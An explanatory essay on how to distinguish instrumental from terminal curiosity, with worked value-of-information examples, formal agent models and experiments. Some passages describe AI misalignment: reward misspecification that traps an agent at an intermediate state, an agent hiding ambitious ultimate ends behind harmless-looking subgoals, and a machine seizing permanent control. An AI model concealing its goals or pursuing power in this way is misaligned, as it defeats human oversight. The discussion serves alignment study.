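# How to tell curiosity as a means from curiosity as an end, and what observed curiosity shows about intelligent minds

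## Two reasons to want knowledge, and the claim at stake

Curiosity is the tendency to seek information. People show it when they read about distant stars, as do animals when they explore a new cage and some computer programs when they try actions whose results they cannot yet predict. An agent, meaning anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, may seek information because it expects the information to help it get something else, or because it wants to know for its own sake.

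The same act often fits both reasons. Suppose a prospector collects soil from a hillside and sends it to a laboratory to measure its copper content. She may have an option on the land and plan to buy only if the copper content is high, or she may have no option and no money but have wondered for years how copper ends up in that kind of soil. Someone watching her dig cannot tell which reason she has.

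A *final goal*, which many writers call a *terminal goal*, is one that an agent wants for its own sake. *Instrumental curiosity* is the search for information only because the agent expects it to serve some other goal. *Terminal curiosity* is the search for information as a final goal, whether or not it serves anything else. One person can have both. For example, a geologist may love learning about rocks and also need the salary.

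Anyone who tries to read goals off choices runs into the same ambiguity. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that watches a woman named Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If Alice likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. The paper puts the difference in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Write $r(s)$ for the reward of being in situation $s$, and $r_*$ for the highest average reward per step that the agent could sustain. The value of $s$ is what an agent that acts optimally can expect from there on, relative to that average:

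$$V_*(s) = \lim_{\gamma \uparrow 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \,(r(S_t) - r_*) \,\Big|\, S_0 = s\right]$$

$S_t$ is the situation at step $t$, and $\gamma$ sets the discount on later steps, which vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Final goals appear in $r$. Something wanted only as a means can have a low $r$ and a high $V_*$, such as a hot climb to a hillside that may hold copper.

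In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligence has very little bearing on what goes into $r$. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which can serve any end. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which agents are possible, and he adds that building a chosen goal into a machine could still be hard. He lists scientific curiosity among the traits we should not assume in a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human.

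Bostrom nevertheless expects such a mind to seek a great deal of knowledge. Better information improves decisions whatever their purpose, so agents with very different final goals have reason to collect it. He calls this pattern instrumental convergence. Both sides of the dispute predict curious behavior from intelligent machines, but they disagree about the *convergence claim*, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents tend to end up with knowledge, or intelligence itself, as a final goal.

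### Behavior, drive and final goal

The convergence claim is appealing partly because the word *curiosity* is used loosely. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares (2023) separates three things that people often confuse. The first is a set of behaviors that help a mind figure out the world: noticing a surprise, attending to it, and staying with it until it is explained. The second is the drive that evolution used to produce those behaviors in humans. The third is caring about curiosity as an end, as one of the things that make life worth living.

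A person can have one of these without the other. A student who hates chemistry but works through the textbook to get into medical school does much of what a curious student would do, without feeling curious. Someone who keeps opening gossip sites at midnight feels a strong drive to know more and may wish they didn't.

Soares uses survival to explain why the behavior does not entail the final goal. A robot that fetches coffee has to avoid trucks because, in a line he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Fear of death could keep the robot off the road, but it could also simply reason that it won't deliver the coffee if a truck crushes it, and reject any plan that leads to that. The need for the behavior shows only that something in the robot must produce it. Similarly, an AI that is to achieve difficult things probably has to investigate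 what surprises it, but it might do so from a drive, a love of knowledge or calculation alone. Soares suspects that it will not care about curiosity as humans do, though he does not rule out something like a human drive.

In a reply to Soares's post, one reader grants that a superintelligent mind could use planning to pursue every useful inquiry, but argues that a mind in training is not yet superintelligent, and that a curiosity drive is a very effective supplement to its other rewards. This leaves Soares's logic intact but shifts the dispute to causes, since whatever makes minds intelligent may also make them value knowledge.

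### Three versions of the convergence claim

The boldest version comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher known for championing runaway technological change. Land starts from drives that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described as useful for almost any goal, including self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. He holds that these drives, usually seen as means, are the only real purposes there are. Malcolm Pollack (2017), in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes the key sentence: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." Hypertrophy is overgrowth, and Land thinks intelligence is the means that outgrows all the others.

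Land calls the resulting desire the *will-to-think* and argues for it by adapting an older thought experiment, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill because he is currently against killing. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he cannot foresee, since he could follow the reasons for the change only after taking it. To refuse the pill is to trust something more than intelligence as a guide to what to do, but any reason Gandhi gave for that trust would itself be a piece of thinking. Land concludes that anyone who thinks the question through has already sided with thought, and that minds that refuse will lose in the long run to minds that accept.

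The argument is clever but proves too little. Anyone who deliberates relies on thinking, as a carpenter relies on a hammer, but that doesn't mean they want it for its own sake. Gandhi could also turn down this pill and look for a safer way to become smarter. Even if every final value in nature began as a means, that gives no special reason to expect knowledge to become a final value, since the human taste for sugar began the same way. Pollack finds the historical claim plausible but draws the opposite conclusion from it, that if nature supplies no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own ends, including human ones.

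If Land is right, terminal curiosity should rise with intelligence in all minds, however they originated. Very intelligent minds should also welcome new understanding even when it threatens the goals they already have.

A more guarded version appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong in April 2026, in an essay that builds on Land but concedes much more to the critics. The author agrees that strange minds are possible, including the stock superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips, and that curiosity can show up in behavior without being a final goal. The author's claim is about which minds win in competition. If a machine devoted to paperclips learns physics, it has to work out again what counts as a paperclip each time its picture of the world changes. A rival that wants greater capability has less of this work to do, and over many rounds of competition the difference may add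 up. The author also argues that intelligence helps in nearly every niche, unlike an ordinary adaptation such as a claw, which helps in only one, so the minds that last should be those that value intelligence for its own sake.

The argument here depends on how large the paperclip machine's extra burden is, and a mind that wants intelligence for its own sake has a burden too, because it will keep acquiring intelligence after more of it has stopped being useful. A rival that wants intelligence only as a means will stop in time and use the resources it saves for something else. Evolution sometimes produces the same kind of saving. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently and digests part of its own brain.

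The author worries more about another objection, that a machine with a petty goal might win once, early on, and then suppress every competitor, so that selection stops. The author replies that permanent control would demand enormous intelligence. That seems right, but it is another instrumental reason to be intelligent, and the paperclip machine could act on it too.

This version predicts that minds with a long history of open competition will have terminal curiosity, aimed at knowledge that raises general ability. It predicts little about minds without such a history.

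Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, offers a version that starts from how developers train AI systems and requires neither an argument about the nature of thought nor a war among machines. A program attempts tasks, receives reward for good results, and changes in ways that make the rewarded behavior more likely. If investigating leads to reward in nearly every task, the program may come to want investigation for its own sake. Ngo calls such goals "convergent final goals" and includes curiosity among the examples. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Ngo wrote with colleagues, gives the rule of thumb behind the idea: other things being equal, a system is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal goes along with reward. The paper's example is acquiring resources, which many real tasks require. Knowledge fits the same pattern.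 AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of future AI development, lists it alongside power and resources in one hypothesis about what an advanced system might end up wanting.

Marklund and colleagues show how the reward itself can go wrong. Developers often infer a reward function from human choices. People compare two short stretches of behavior, and a program looks for the rewards that best explain their preferences. But people judge a stretch partly by where it leads. The paper proves that if they do this and the program assumes they don't, the inferred reward equals the value function plus a constant, so the program treats situations that are useful only as means as if they were ends. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same starting point, enough to link all the situations together.

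A three-state model in the same paper shows how badly this can turn out. An agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward $M$, after which it returns to the common state. Suppose, for illustration, that the wait averages 100 steps, so a full trip takes about 102. Now suppose the reward function mistakenly assigns $M/20$ to the intermediate state. An agent that keeps making the trip receives $1.05M$ every 102 steps, or roughly $M/97$ per step, while an agent that stays in the intermediate state receives $M/20$ per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 on every step, the worst result any policy could produce.

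The trap requires a goal that the agent can rarely reach and a means that it can repeat at will. Research seems to fit, since one can always study more, while cures are rare. Still, a faulty reward function would not necessarily produce a mind that loves knowledge. The trained system might want what the function rewards, the reward itself, or something else that happened to accompany both. Training also will not reinforce inquiry where it does not lead to reward. As a commenter on Soares's post points out, agents do not learn to explore if they can solve their environment without exploring.

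Ngo also doesn't expect a learned curiosity to stay as it is. In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) suggests that AI systems may combine their early values into simpler and broader ones. Curiosity and the desires for tools and resources might merge into a single desire for power over the world, and knowledge would then be a means again. One commenter asks why an agent that values three things would replace them with a fourth. Ngo answers that early values are often too vague to resolve the conflicts between them, and that a broader value can. He agrees that the idea is very speculative, and he doubts that motives divide cleanly into intrinsic and instrumental ones.

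On this account, curiosity should reflect the training that produced it. A system should be keen on the kinds of inquiry that training rewarded and should keep pursuing them for a while after the reward stops. A system whose tasks never called for inquiry should show little curiosity.

Only Land's version contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The thesis is about which agents could exist, so it could be true even if every actual superintelligence loved knowledge. The selection and training versions are about which minds are common, so evidence about real minds can count for or against them. Refuting the orthogonality thesis would not show that values converge, because they might change in many different directions as minds grow smarter.

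### How behavior can separate the motives

Evidence about real minds has to come largely from what they do, but the two kinds of curiosity often lead to the same acts. *Ultimate ends may be easily hidable behind convergent subgoals*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes the more general point that agents with very different ultimate ends pursue the same generally useful subgoals. An agent could therefore get most of the way to an ambitious aim while acting almost exactly as a harmless agent would. An observer who only sees an agent gather knowledge learns very little about why it does so.

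The observer needs a *behavioral signature*, meaning a situation in which the two motives lead to different acts. The same long comment under Soares's post describes an agent that explores optimally for the sake of its reward. A naive observer might credit it with a curiosity drive, but it places no intrinsic value on information. It would not be curious in some places where the observer expected it to be, and those places are where the observer can tell the two motives apart.

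So change the prospector's circumstances. Suppose she sold her option yesterday, has no other use for the result, and still pays the laboratory to finish the test. Now the land deal cannot explain her interest. Agents with a bit of both motives will fall somewhere in between, and the informative quantity is how much they will give up for knowledge that does nothing else for them. Theory and experiment offer four such situations, in each of which an agent with purely instrumental curiosity should hold back:

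- It ignores a decision-irrelevant fact, one that would leave its best choice unchanged whatever the fact turned out to be, as the copper content would if the prospector meant to buy the land regardless.
- It stops gathering information once the next piece costs more than it is worth, which depends on how much better the agent expects to choose with it, even if a great deal remains unknown.
- It ignores noise, variation that no amount of observation would make predictable, whereas a mind that prizes surprise for its own sake can get stuck listening to the static on a radio.
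- It refuses knowledge that would damage its other goals, as the prospector might leave the laboratory's envelope shut if the law obliged her to tell the seller whatever she learned.

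## How each motive puts a price on information

In all four situations, an agent with purely instrumental curiosity weighs how much a piece of information would help its other goals against what the agent would have to give up to get it. To predict when such an agent will hold back, an observer has to quantify both.

The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do, by its own goals, if it learns something before it chooses. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, traces the idea to Howard, Raiffa and Schlaifer, decision theorists who worked it out in the 1960s. Suppose an agent must choose an act $a$ without knowing which state $s$ the world is in. It gives each state a probability $P(s)$, and $U(a,s)$ is how much it values the outcome of act $a$ in state $s$. Before choosing, it could run a test $E$, which will give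 one of several results $e$. The value of the test is

$$\mathrm{VOI}(E) = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid e)\,U(a,s)\;-\;\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

The first term is the expected value of running the test and then choosing the best act given the result. The agent doesn't know the result yet, so it averages over the possible results. The second term is the expected value of the best act chosen now. If this is the agent's last chance to learn, it should run the test whenever the first term exceeds the second by more than the test's price.

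### The prospector's two tests

While the prospector still holds her option on the hillside, she can sell it for $50,000 or use it and mine. Mining brings in $100,000 if the hill is rich in copper and nothing if it is poor, and she thinks there is a 0.4 chance that it is rich. She cares only about how much money she makes on average. Mining is worth 0.4 × $100,000 = $40,000, so without further information she sells.

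With a perfect test, she would mine in the 40% of cases where the hill is rich and sell in the rest. That gives her 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 on average, so perfect information is worth 20.

Real laboratories make mistakes, so suppose hers is right 80% of the time, whether the hill is rich or poor. It will report copper with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. After such a report, the chance that the hill is rich rises to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, and she mines. After a negative report, the chance falls to 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14, and she sells. Her average payoff with the test is 0.44 × 72.7 + 0.56 × 50 = 60, so the test is worth 10, half as much as a perfect one.

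Suppose the first result was positive and a second laboratory offers an equally accurate test, with errors independent of the first laboratory's. No third test exists. The second result has a 0.64 probability of being positive, which would raise the chance of a rich hill to 0.91, and she would mine as planned. It has a 0.36 probability of being negative, which would bring the chance back to 0.4, and she would sell instead. She can expect about 76.4 with the second test and 72.7 without it, so the second test is worth about 3.6.

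If the first result was negative, a positive second result only raises the chance back to 0.4, where selling is still better. A second negative lowers it to 0.04. She will sell no matter what the second laboratory reports, so its test is worth nothing to her.

That value is zero only because there is no third test. If there were one, a positive second result would return her to where she started, and a further test from there would be worth 10. The second result would be positive two times in seven, so access to both remaining tests would be worth about 2.9 if they were free. An observer who overlooked the third test would see her pay for a seemingly useless one and might conclude that she values geological knowledge for its own sake.

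### Good's theorem

None of these values is negative. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything they know about the race to one based only on the jockey, when each may be correctly calculated from its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that several people had the answer before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

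The proof is short. Let $a^*$ be the act that looks best now. Whatever result $e$ the test gives, the agent can still do $a^*$, so the best act open to it afterwards must be at least as good:

$$\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid e)\,U(a,s) \;\ge\; \sum_s P(s\mid e)\,U(a^*,s)$$

Multiplying both sides by $P(e)$ and summing over all the results turns the left side into the expected value of testing first and choosing afterwards. On the right, $\sum_e P(e)P(s\mid e)$ equals $P(s)$, so that side becomes $\sum_s P(s)\,U(a^*,s)$, the expected value of choosing now. The value of information is the left side minus the right side, so it cannot be negative. It is zero exactly when $a^*$ is still a best act after every result that could occur.

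Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, spell out what the proof takes for granted:

- The information costs nothing, in time and effort as well as money.
- Looking leaves the world as it was. The agent has the same acts to choose from afterwards, and each act still has the same value in each state.
- The probabilities of the states do not depend on which act the agent chooses, or on whether it decides to look.
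- The agent is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the act that is best by its present goals.
- It will learn exactly one of the listed results, and nothing besides.

Each of these can fail. A plot summary, for example, can spoil a crime novel. But they all suit the prospector well enough, apart from the laboratory's fee.

Skyrms also shows that the theorem holds under weaker assumptions than those listed. The agent only has to regard the coming change in its beliefs as genuine learning, even if it won't become certain of anything. This implies that it expects its future probabilities to equal its present ones on average. The change can come from thinking alone, without new information from outside. So an agent with any goals has a reason to think before it acts, provided thinking takes no time or other resources.

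The theorem also weakens a natural piece of evidence for terminal curiosity, which is that people tend to take an interest in whatever they can find out without giving anything up. An agent that valued knowledge only as a means would have reason to accept almost all such information too. When the information has no value for its other goals, the theorem leaves that agent indifferent, so it might still look. Seeing an agent look therefore tells an observer about its motive only if looking requires some sacrifice, even a small one.

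A graph that Skyrms uses makes the zeros easier to see. It plots the expected value of the prospector's best act against the chance that the hill is rich. The line stays flat at 50 until the chance reaches 0.5, where mining becomes the better act, and then climbs to 100. A test splits her present belief into two possible later beliefs, one higher and one lower, with the present belief as their average. If the two lie on opposite sides of the bend, the line's average height at those two points is greater than its height at the present belief, and the difference is the value of the test. After a positive first result, the second test splits 0.73 into 0.91 and 0.4, which are on opposite sides of the bend. After a negative one, it splits 0.14 into 0.4 and 0.04, which are both on the flat part, so she gains nothing.

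### Counting knowledge in bits

An agent that wants knowledge for its own sake needs a measure of knowledge that makes no reference to acts or payoffs. The usual choice is *information gain*, the expected reduction in an agent's uncertainty about how the world works. Researchers measure uncertainty by its entropy. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

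$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 bit when the answers are equally likely and 0 when the agent is certain.

Take the prospector after a negative first result, and count only what the tests reveal. Her uncertainty is $H(1/7)$, or 0.592 bits. With probability 2/7 the second test comes back positive, and her uncertainty rises to $H(0.4)$, or 0.971 bits. With probability 5/7 it comes back negative and her uncertainty falls to $H(0.04)$, or 0.242 bits. The expected gain is

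$$0.592 - \left(\tfrac{2}{7}\times 0.971 + \tfrac{5}{7}\times 0.242\right) \approx 0.14 \text{ bits}$$

A positive result would leave her less certain than she was before, but on average she learns something. If she valued information gain, she would pay for this test. If she wanted only money, she would not pay a cent. The same calculation for the other tests gives:

| Test | Value of information (thousands of dollars) | Information gain (bits) |
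|---|---|---|
| First test | 10 | 0.27 |
| Second test, after a positive result | 3.6 | 0.22 |
| Second test, after a negative result | 0 | 0.14 |

The gap in the last row comes from the shapes of the two curves. The value of the prospector's best act is a line with one bend, so a test can change her beliefs about the copper a good deal and still gain her nothing if they stay on the same side of the bend. Entropy is curved everywhere, so any test that changes her beliefs brings some information.

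The two measures also respond differently to stakes. If all the payoffs were ten times as large, each test would be worth ten times as much money but would still bring the same number of bits. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in AI assistants that must decide whether to ask a user another question or get on with the task. The assistant estimates how much each question would improve its final choice, subtracts a penalty for bothering the user, and acts once no question would bring a net gain. In a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with medical diagnoses, worth 10, this method scored 14.14 when the penalty was small. The best version of a rival rule, which kept asking until the model's confidence was high enough, scored 11.49. The assistant asks a lot of questions when a diagnosis is at stake, but its rule values the answers only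 for improving the final choice.

### An agent that wants only knowledge

The purest formal model of terminal curiosity is the *knowledge-seeking agent*, whose only goal is to gain information about its world. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced it as an alternative to agents that depend on a teacher for rewards. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extended it to worlds that involve chance.

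The agent starts with a set $\mathcal{M}$ of hypotheses about its world. Each hypothesis $\nu$ assigns a probability $\nu(e)$ to every observation $e$ that might follow an action, and the agent gives the hypothesis a weight $w(\nu)$ according to how strongly it believes it. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation. Its utility from an observation is the fall in the entropy of the weights:

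$$u(e) = \mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot)\big) - \mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot\mid e)\big)$$

It then chooses actions to maximize this utility over the future, discounting later gains.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that turns the model into working software, derives what the agent expects to gain from a single action. After Bayes' rule and some rearranging, the expected utility comes to

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi), \qquad \xi(e)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$$

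Here $\xi$ is the agent's overall prediction, a weighted average over its hypotheses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the predictions of one hypothesis depart from that average. An action is therefore informative to the extent that the hypotheses the agent still takes seriously predict different results. Noise to which every hypothesis assigns the same probabilities provides no information. In the prospector's useless test, the probability of a positive result is 0.8 if the hill is rich and 0.2 if it is poor. These hypotheses have weights of 1/7 and 6/7, so the average probability is 2/7. The divergences are 0.82 bits and 0.028 bits, and their weighted sum is 0.14 bits, as before.

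Aslanides ran the knowledge-seeking agent in a ten-by-ten maze where one square gives a reward three times out of four. In one run, the agent first reached that square around step 72, then left to explore the rest of the maze. It had visited every reachable square well before step 200 but was still exploring at that point, because it could keep learning about the chance of a reward on each square.

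The thesis also tested reward-seeking agents in the same maze, and their behavior shows that exploration is an unreliable guide to motive. One agent believed from the start that the maze held exactly one rewarding square, so it had no reason to search further once it had found that square. Another believed that any square might be rewarding, whatever it had found elsewhere, so it kept exploring after it had found the only source of reward and collected less reward as a result. Both agents wanted only reward, but they explored differently because they had different beliefs about the maze.

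These agents are based on AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent that considers every computable world and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. As Aslanides notes in *AIXIjs*, a website that accompanies the thesis, the knowledge-seeking agents differ from AIXI only in their utility functions. One can therefore turn a reward seeker into a knowledge seeker without changing its ability to predict or plan, which clearly illustrates the orthogonality thesis. This does not count against the convergence claim, though, because the model fixes the utility function permanently.

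An agent whose only final goal is knowledge still has uses for other things. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids traps it could never escape, since an agent stuck in a pit has little left to learn. It would also look after its money if money could buy experiments. But it has no reason to prefer a good outcome to a bad one when both teach it the same amount. Suppose it has the prospector's option after two negative results, and what the mine reveals also counts as knowledge. Mining is now worth 4 thousand dollars on average and selling is worth 50 thousand, but mining would resolve the last 0.24 bits of uncertainty about whether the hill is rich. The agent gives up the 46 thousand dollar difference to learn this, unless it could learn more by selling the option and buying a telescope.

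### A little curiosity among other goals

Few people think that humans or AI systems resemble this agent. A more plausible mind has ordinary goals and also cares somewhat about knowledge. The simplest model adds the two together:

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{goal}} + \beta \times \text{information gain}$$

The weight $\beta$ is how much of its other goals the agent will give up for one bit of information. Offered a final test at price $c$, the agent buys it if $\mathrm{VOI} + \beta\,\mathrm{IG} > c$, where IG is the information gain. A purely instrumental agent buys it if $\mathrm{VOI} > c$. The two therefore act differently only when the price lies between $\mathrm{VOI}$ and $\mathrm{VOI} + \beta\,\mathrm{IG}$.

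Suppose the prospector would pay a thousand dollars for a bit of information, so that $\beta = 1$. Her curiosity affects whether she buys the first test only if it costs between 10,000 and 10,270 dollars. It affects whether she buys a second test only if that test costs between 3,640 and 3,860 dollars after a positive result, or between 0 and 140 dollars after a negative one. At any other price she acts as she would if she cared only about money. A small weight on curiosity changes her choice only when the test's goal value is close to its price.

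These ranges are similar in width, but the last is far more useful to an observer. To detect her curiosity after a positive result, he must know the value of the second test to within about 0.2. If he thought a rich hill would bring in 105 when it would really bring in 100, he would value the test at 2.9 instead of 3.6, an error more than three times as large as the effect he is looking for. After a negative result, the same mistake doesn't matter, because the second test is worth nothing to her as long as a rich hill brings in less than 125. If she pays even 100 dollars for it, she is interested in something besides the mine.

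Engineers build mixed agents on purpose. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses experiments by adding a weighted information gain to a penalty for poor outcomes. In a search for drugs, it found 9.75 new families of active molecules on average, while a greedy search found 2. The paper presents the program's curiosity as a search for knowledge only so far as knowledge can improve action. But once the designer chooses which unknown quantity the program should learn about, the formula gives value to all information about that quantity, including information that can no longer affect a decision. A program set to learn whether the hill was rich would put a positive value on the second test after a negative result.

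A companion paper asks how large the weight should be. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, prove that, under certain conditions, such an agent will eventually find the truth and will also keep its total losses within a bound. The central condition is that at every step the weight must be at least

$$\min_x \frac{\text{expected loss from experiment } x}{\text{information gain from experiment } x}$$

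so that at least one available experiment offers information that makes up for its expected loss. With a smaller weight the agent may settle too early on what looks good now. A larger one than necessary weakens both guarantees, since the agent may spend its time on things it has no need to know.

So there is a good reason to give a machine some terminal curiosity even if one cares only about its results, and Ngo suggests that training might do this without anyone intending it. But the reason is weaker for a mind that plans well. Wei points out that an ideal planner needs no bonus for information, because it foresees how each discovery would improve its later choices and counts that improvement in the value of looking. On this view, the bonus makes up for a planner's inability to look far enough ahead, so more intelligent planners should need it less.

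AIXI plans perfectly by its own beliefs, yet Orseau proved in 2010 that in some worlds it stops exploring too soon and does badly ever after. Lattimore's BayesExp, which Aslanides also implements, fixes this by switching motives. It normally seeks reward, but when the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, it seeks only knowledge for a while. As the threshold shrinks toward zero, its performance approaches the best possible. AIXI would not choose this fix for itself, since by its own estimate it already explores the right amount, but an outsider who worried that AIXI's beliefs were badly wrong might.

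### Active inference

The best-known theory that puts practical goals and curiosity into one formula comes from neuroscience. *Active inference*, which Karl Friston and colleagues developed, treats an agent's goals as a kind of prediction. The agent has a probability distribution $\tilde P(o)$ over observations, in which the observations it prefers have high probability. For each plan $a$ it works out a quantity called *expected free energy*, and it chooses the plan for which this is lowest:

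$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid a)}\big[\ln \tilde P(o)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid a)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(s\mid o,a)\,\|\,Q(s\mid a)\big)\Big]$$

$Q$ stands for the agent's own predictions. The first term reflects the plan's practical value, and is low when the agent expects the plan to lead to preferred observations. The second reflects the plan's epistemic value, and is low when the agent expects the observations to change its beliefs about the hidden state $s$ by a large amount. Epistemic value is the same information gain as before, but natural logarithms give it in nats, each of which is about 1.44 bits. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) gives a longer version that also counts what the agent learns about the rules of its world.

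Both terms are logarithms of probabilities, so the agent can add them without a separate exchange rate. The rate is there all the same, hidden in the preferences. Wei writes them as $\tilde P(o) \propto e^{\lambda R(o)}$, where $R$ is ordinary reward and $\lambda$ says how sharply the agent prefers more of it. Minimizing $G$ then amounts to maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\text{information gain}$$

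This is the mixed agent again, with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 per thousand dollars, a nat is worth 10,000 dollars, and the prospector will pay up to about 980 dollars for the second test after a negative result. As her preferences grow sharper, she comes closer to pursuing only money. If she has no preferences among observations, only the information gain is left in the sum, as *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) notes, and she becomes a knowledge seeker.

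Wei gives the best case that active inference does not make curiosity a final goal. In the theory's standard form, the agent plans as if it would learn nothing from what it observes along the way, so it sees no use in testing anything. The epistemic term makes up for this. Wei proves that, under certain assumptions, adding the term tightens the bound on how far the agent can fall short of an ideal reward seeker. The term would then be a rough substitute for the value of information, and the curiosity would be instrumental in purpose.

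But the substitute is very rough. To match the true value of the prospector's first test, a bit would have to be worth about 37 thousand dollars. For the second test, it would have to be worth about 16 thousand dollars after a positive result and nothing after a negative one, so no single exchange rate fits all three cases. Wei's proof also assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats, while the prospector starts with less than 0.7 nats of uncertainty. In a newer form of the theory, called sophisticated active inference, the agent takes its future learning into account when it plans. This already includes what information is worth for its goals, and the epistemic term is added on top. Wei warns that information may distract such an agent from its task if its preferences are not sharp enough.

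Curiosity in active inference is an end in itself in the sense that matters for behavior, because the agent will give something up to learn a fact that cannot help it, regardless of why it was designed or evolved to do so.

Curiosity does not follow automatically from self-preservation, though some accounts of the theory claim that it does. On these accounts, anything that keeps itself in existence must minimize free energy, and doing so over the future produces curiosity. Terminal curiosity would then be close to universal among living things, which would bear directly on convergence. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, checked the step from the present to the future. They found that the most natural way to extend free energy forward in time gives a quantity that discourages exploration, and that subtracting the expected information gain from this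 quantity gives the standard formula. They then derived the epistemic term from another starting point, the aim of making the expected future match the desired one. That aim is a choice about what the agent is for, and the need to stay in existence does not determine it.

An epistemic term can also be present without affecting what the agent does. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries showed this for a popular class of simple models, in which effects are proportional to causes and all errors follow a bell curve. Every plan in these models brings the same amount of information, so the term never favors one plan over another. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) restores the term's influence by making observations clearer in some places than in others. The agent's preferences can still outweigh the information. In one example, a cue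 off the direct path offers information worth 1.72 nats, but the agent's preferences count 4.49 nats against going there.

### Predictions for the four situations

The table assumes that the agents plan well and that the active inference agent has fairly sharp preferences. Noise doesn't help tell the agents apart, because all three curious agents value information gain rather than surprise.

| Situation | Agent with only other goals | Knowledge-seeking agent | Mixed agent with a small weight | Active inference agent |
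|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decision-irrelevant fact at a small price | Declines | Buys, unless the money would buy more knowledge elsewhere | Buys if the price is below the weight times the bits | Buys if the information outweighs the preferred outcomes it gives up |
| A further test that costs more than it is worth | Stops | Goes on while there is something to learn and no better place to learn it | Stops slightly later | Stops later, and later still if its preferences are weaker |
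| Noise | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Knowledge that would damage its other goals | Refuses | Accepts, unless it would learn less in the long run | Refuses unless the damage is very small | Refuses unless the information outweighs the damage |

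## Ignoring facts that cannot change a decision

An agent whose curiosity is purely instrumental should give up nothing to learn a fact that cannot change its decision, such as the result of the prospector's second test after a negative first one. To test whether people behave this way, an experimenter has to charge for the fact and make sure that it is useless to them. One method is to settle a random outcome, such as a lottery prize, before the participants do anything, and then sell them early news of it. They cannot change the outcome, and nothing they do later in the experiment depends on knowing it. Another method is to give them a choice but set the odds so that the same option is better whatever they learn. Researchers call such facts *non-instrumental information*. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* notes that, like humans, a range of mammals and birds prefer signals they cannot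 use, sometimes giving up a lot to get them.

### Paying to hear sooner

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, adapted an animal experiment for people. In their first experiment, 40 staff and students of the University of Melbourne each played 112 lotteries, with an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. During the 18-second wait for each result, five cards turned over, one every three seconds. The participants chose in advance which of two sets of cards to watch. In the informative set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards a loss. In the other set, the colors were random. The participants knew that the outcome was already settled and their choice of cards had no effect on it.

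The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted only from a win. A 5-cent price therefore lowered expected winnings by 2.5 cents, from 10 to 7.5. Looking could not leave anyone with a net loss, so a fear of losses could not distort the choice.

The participants chose the informative set on 44% of trials and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings, something like 30 cents over an hour. Someone who always chose it would have given up about 11%, roughly four times as much. The participants chose it less often as the price rose, but they still sometimes chose it at 5 cents.

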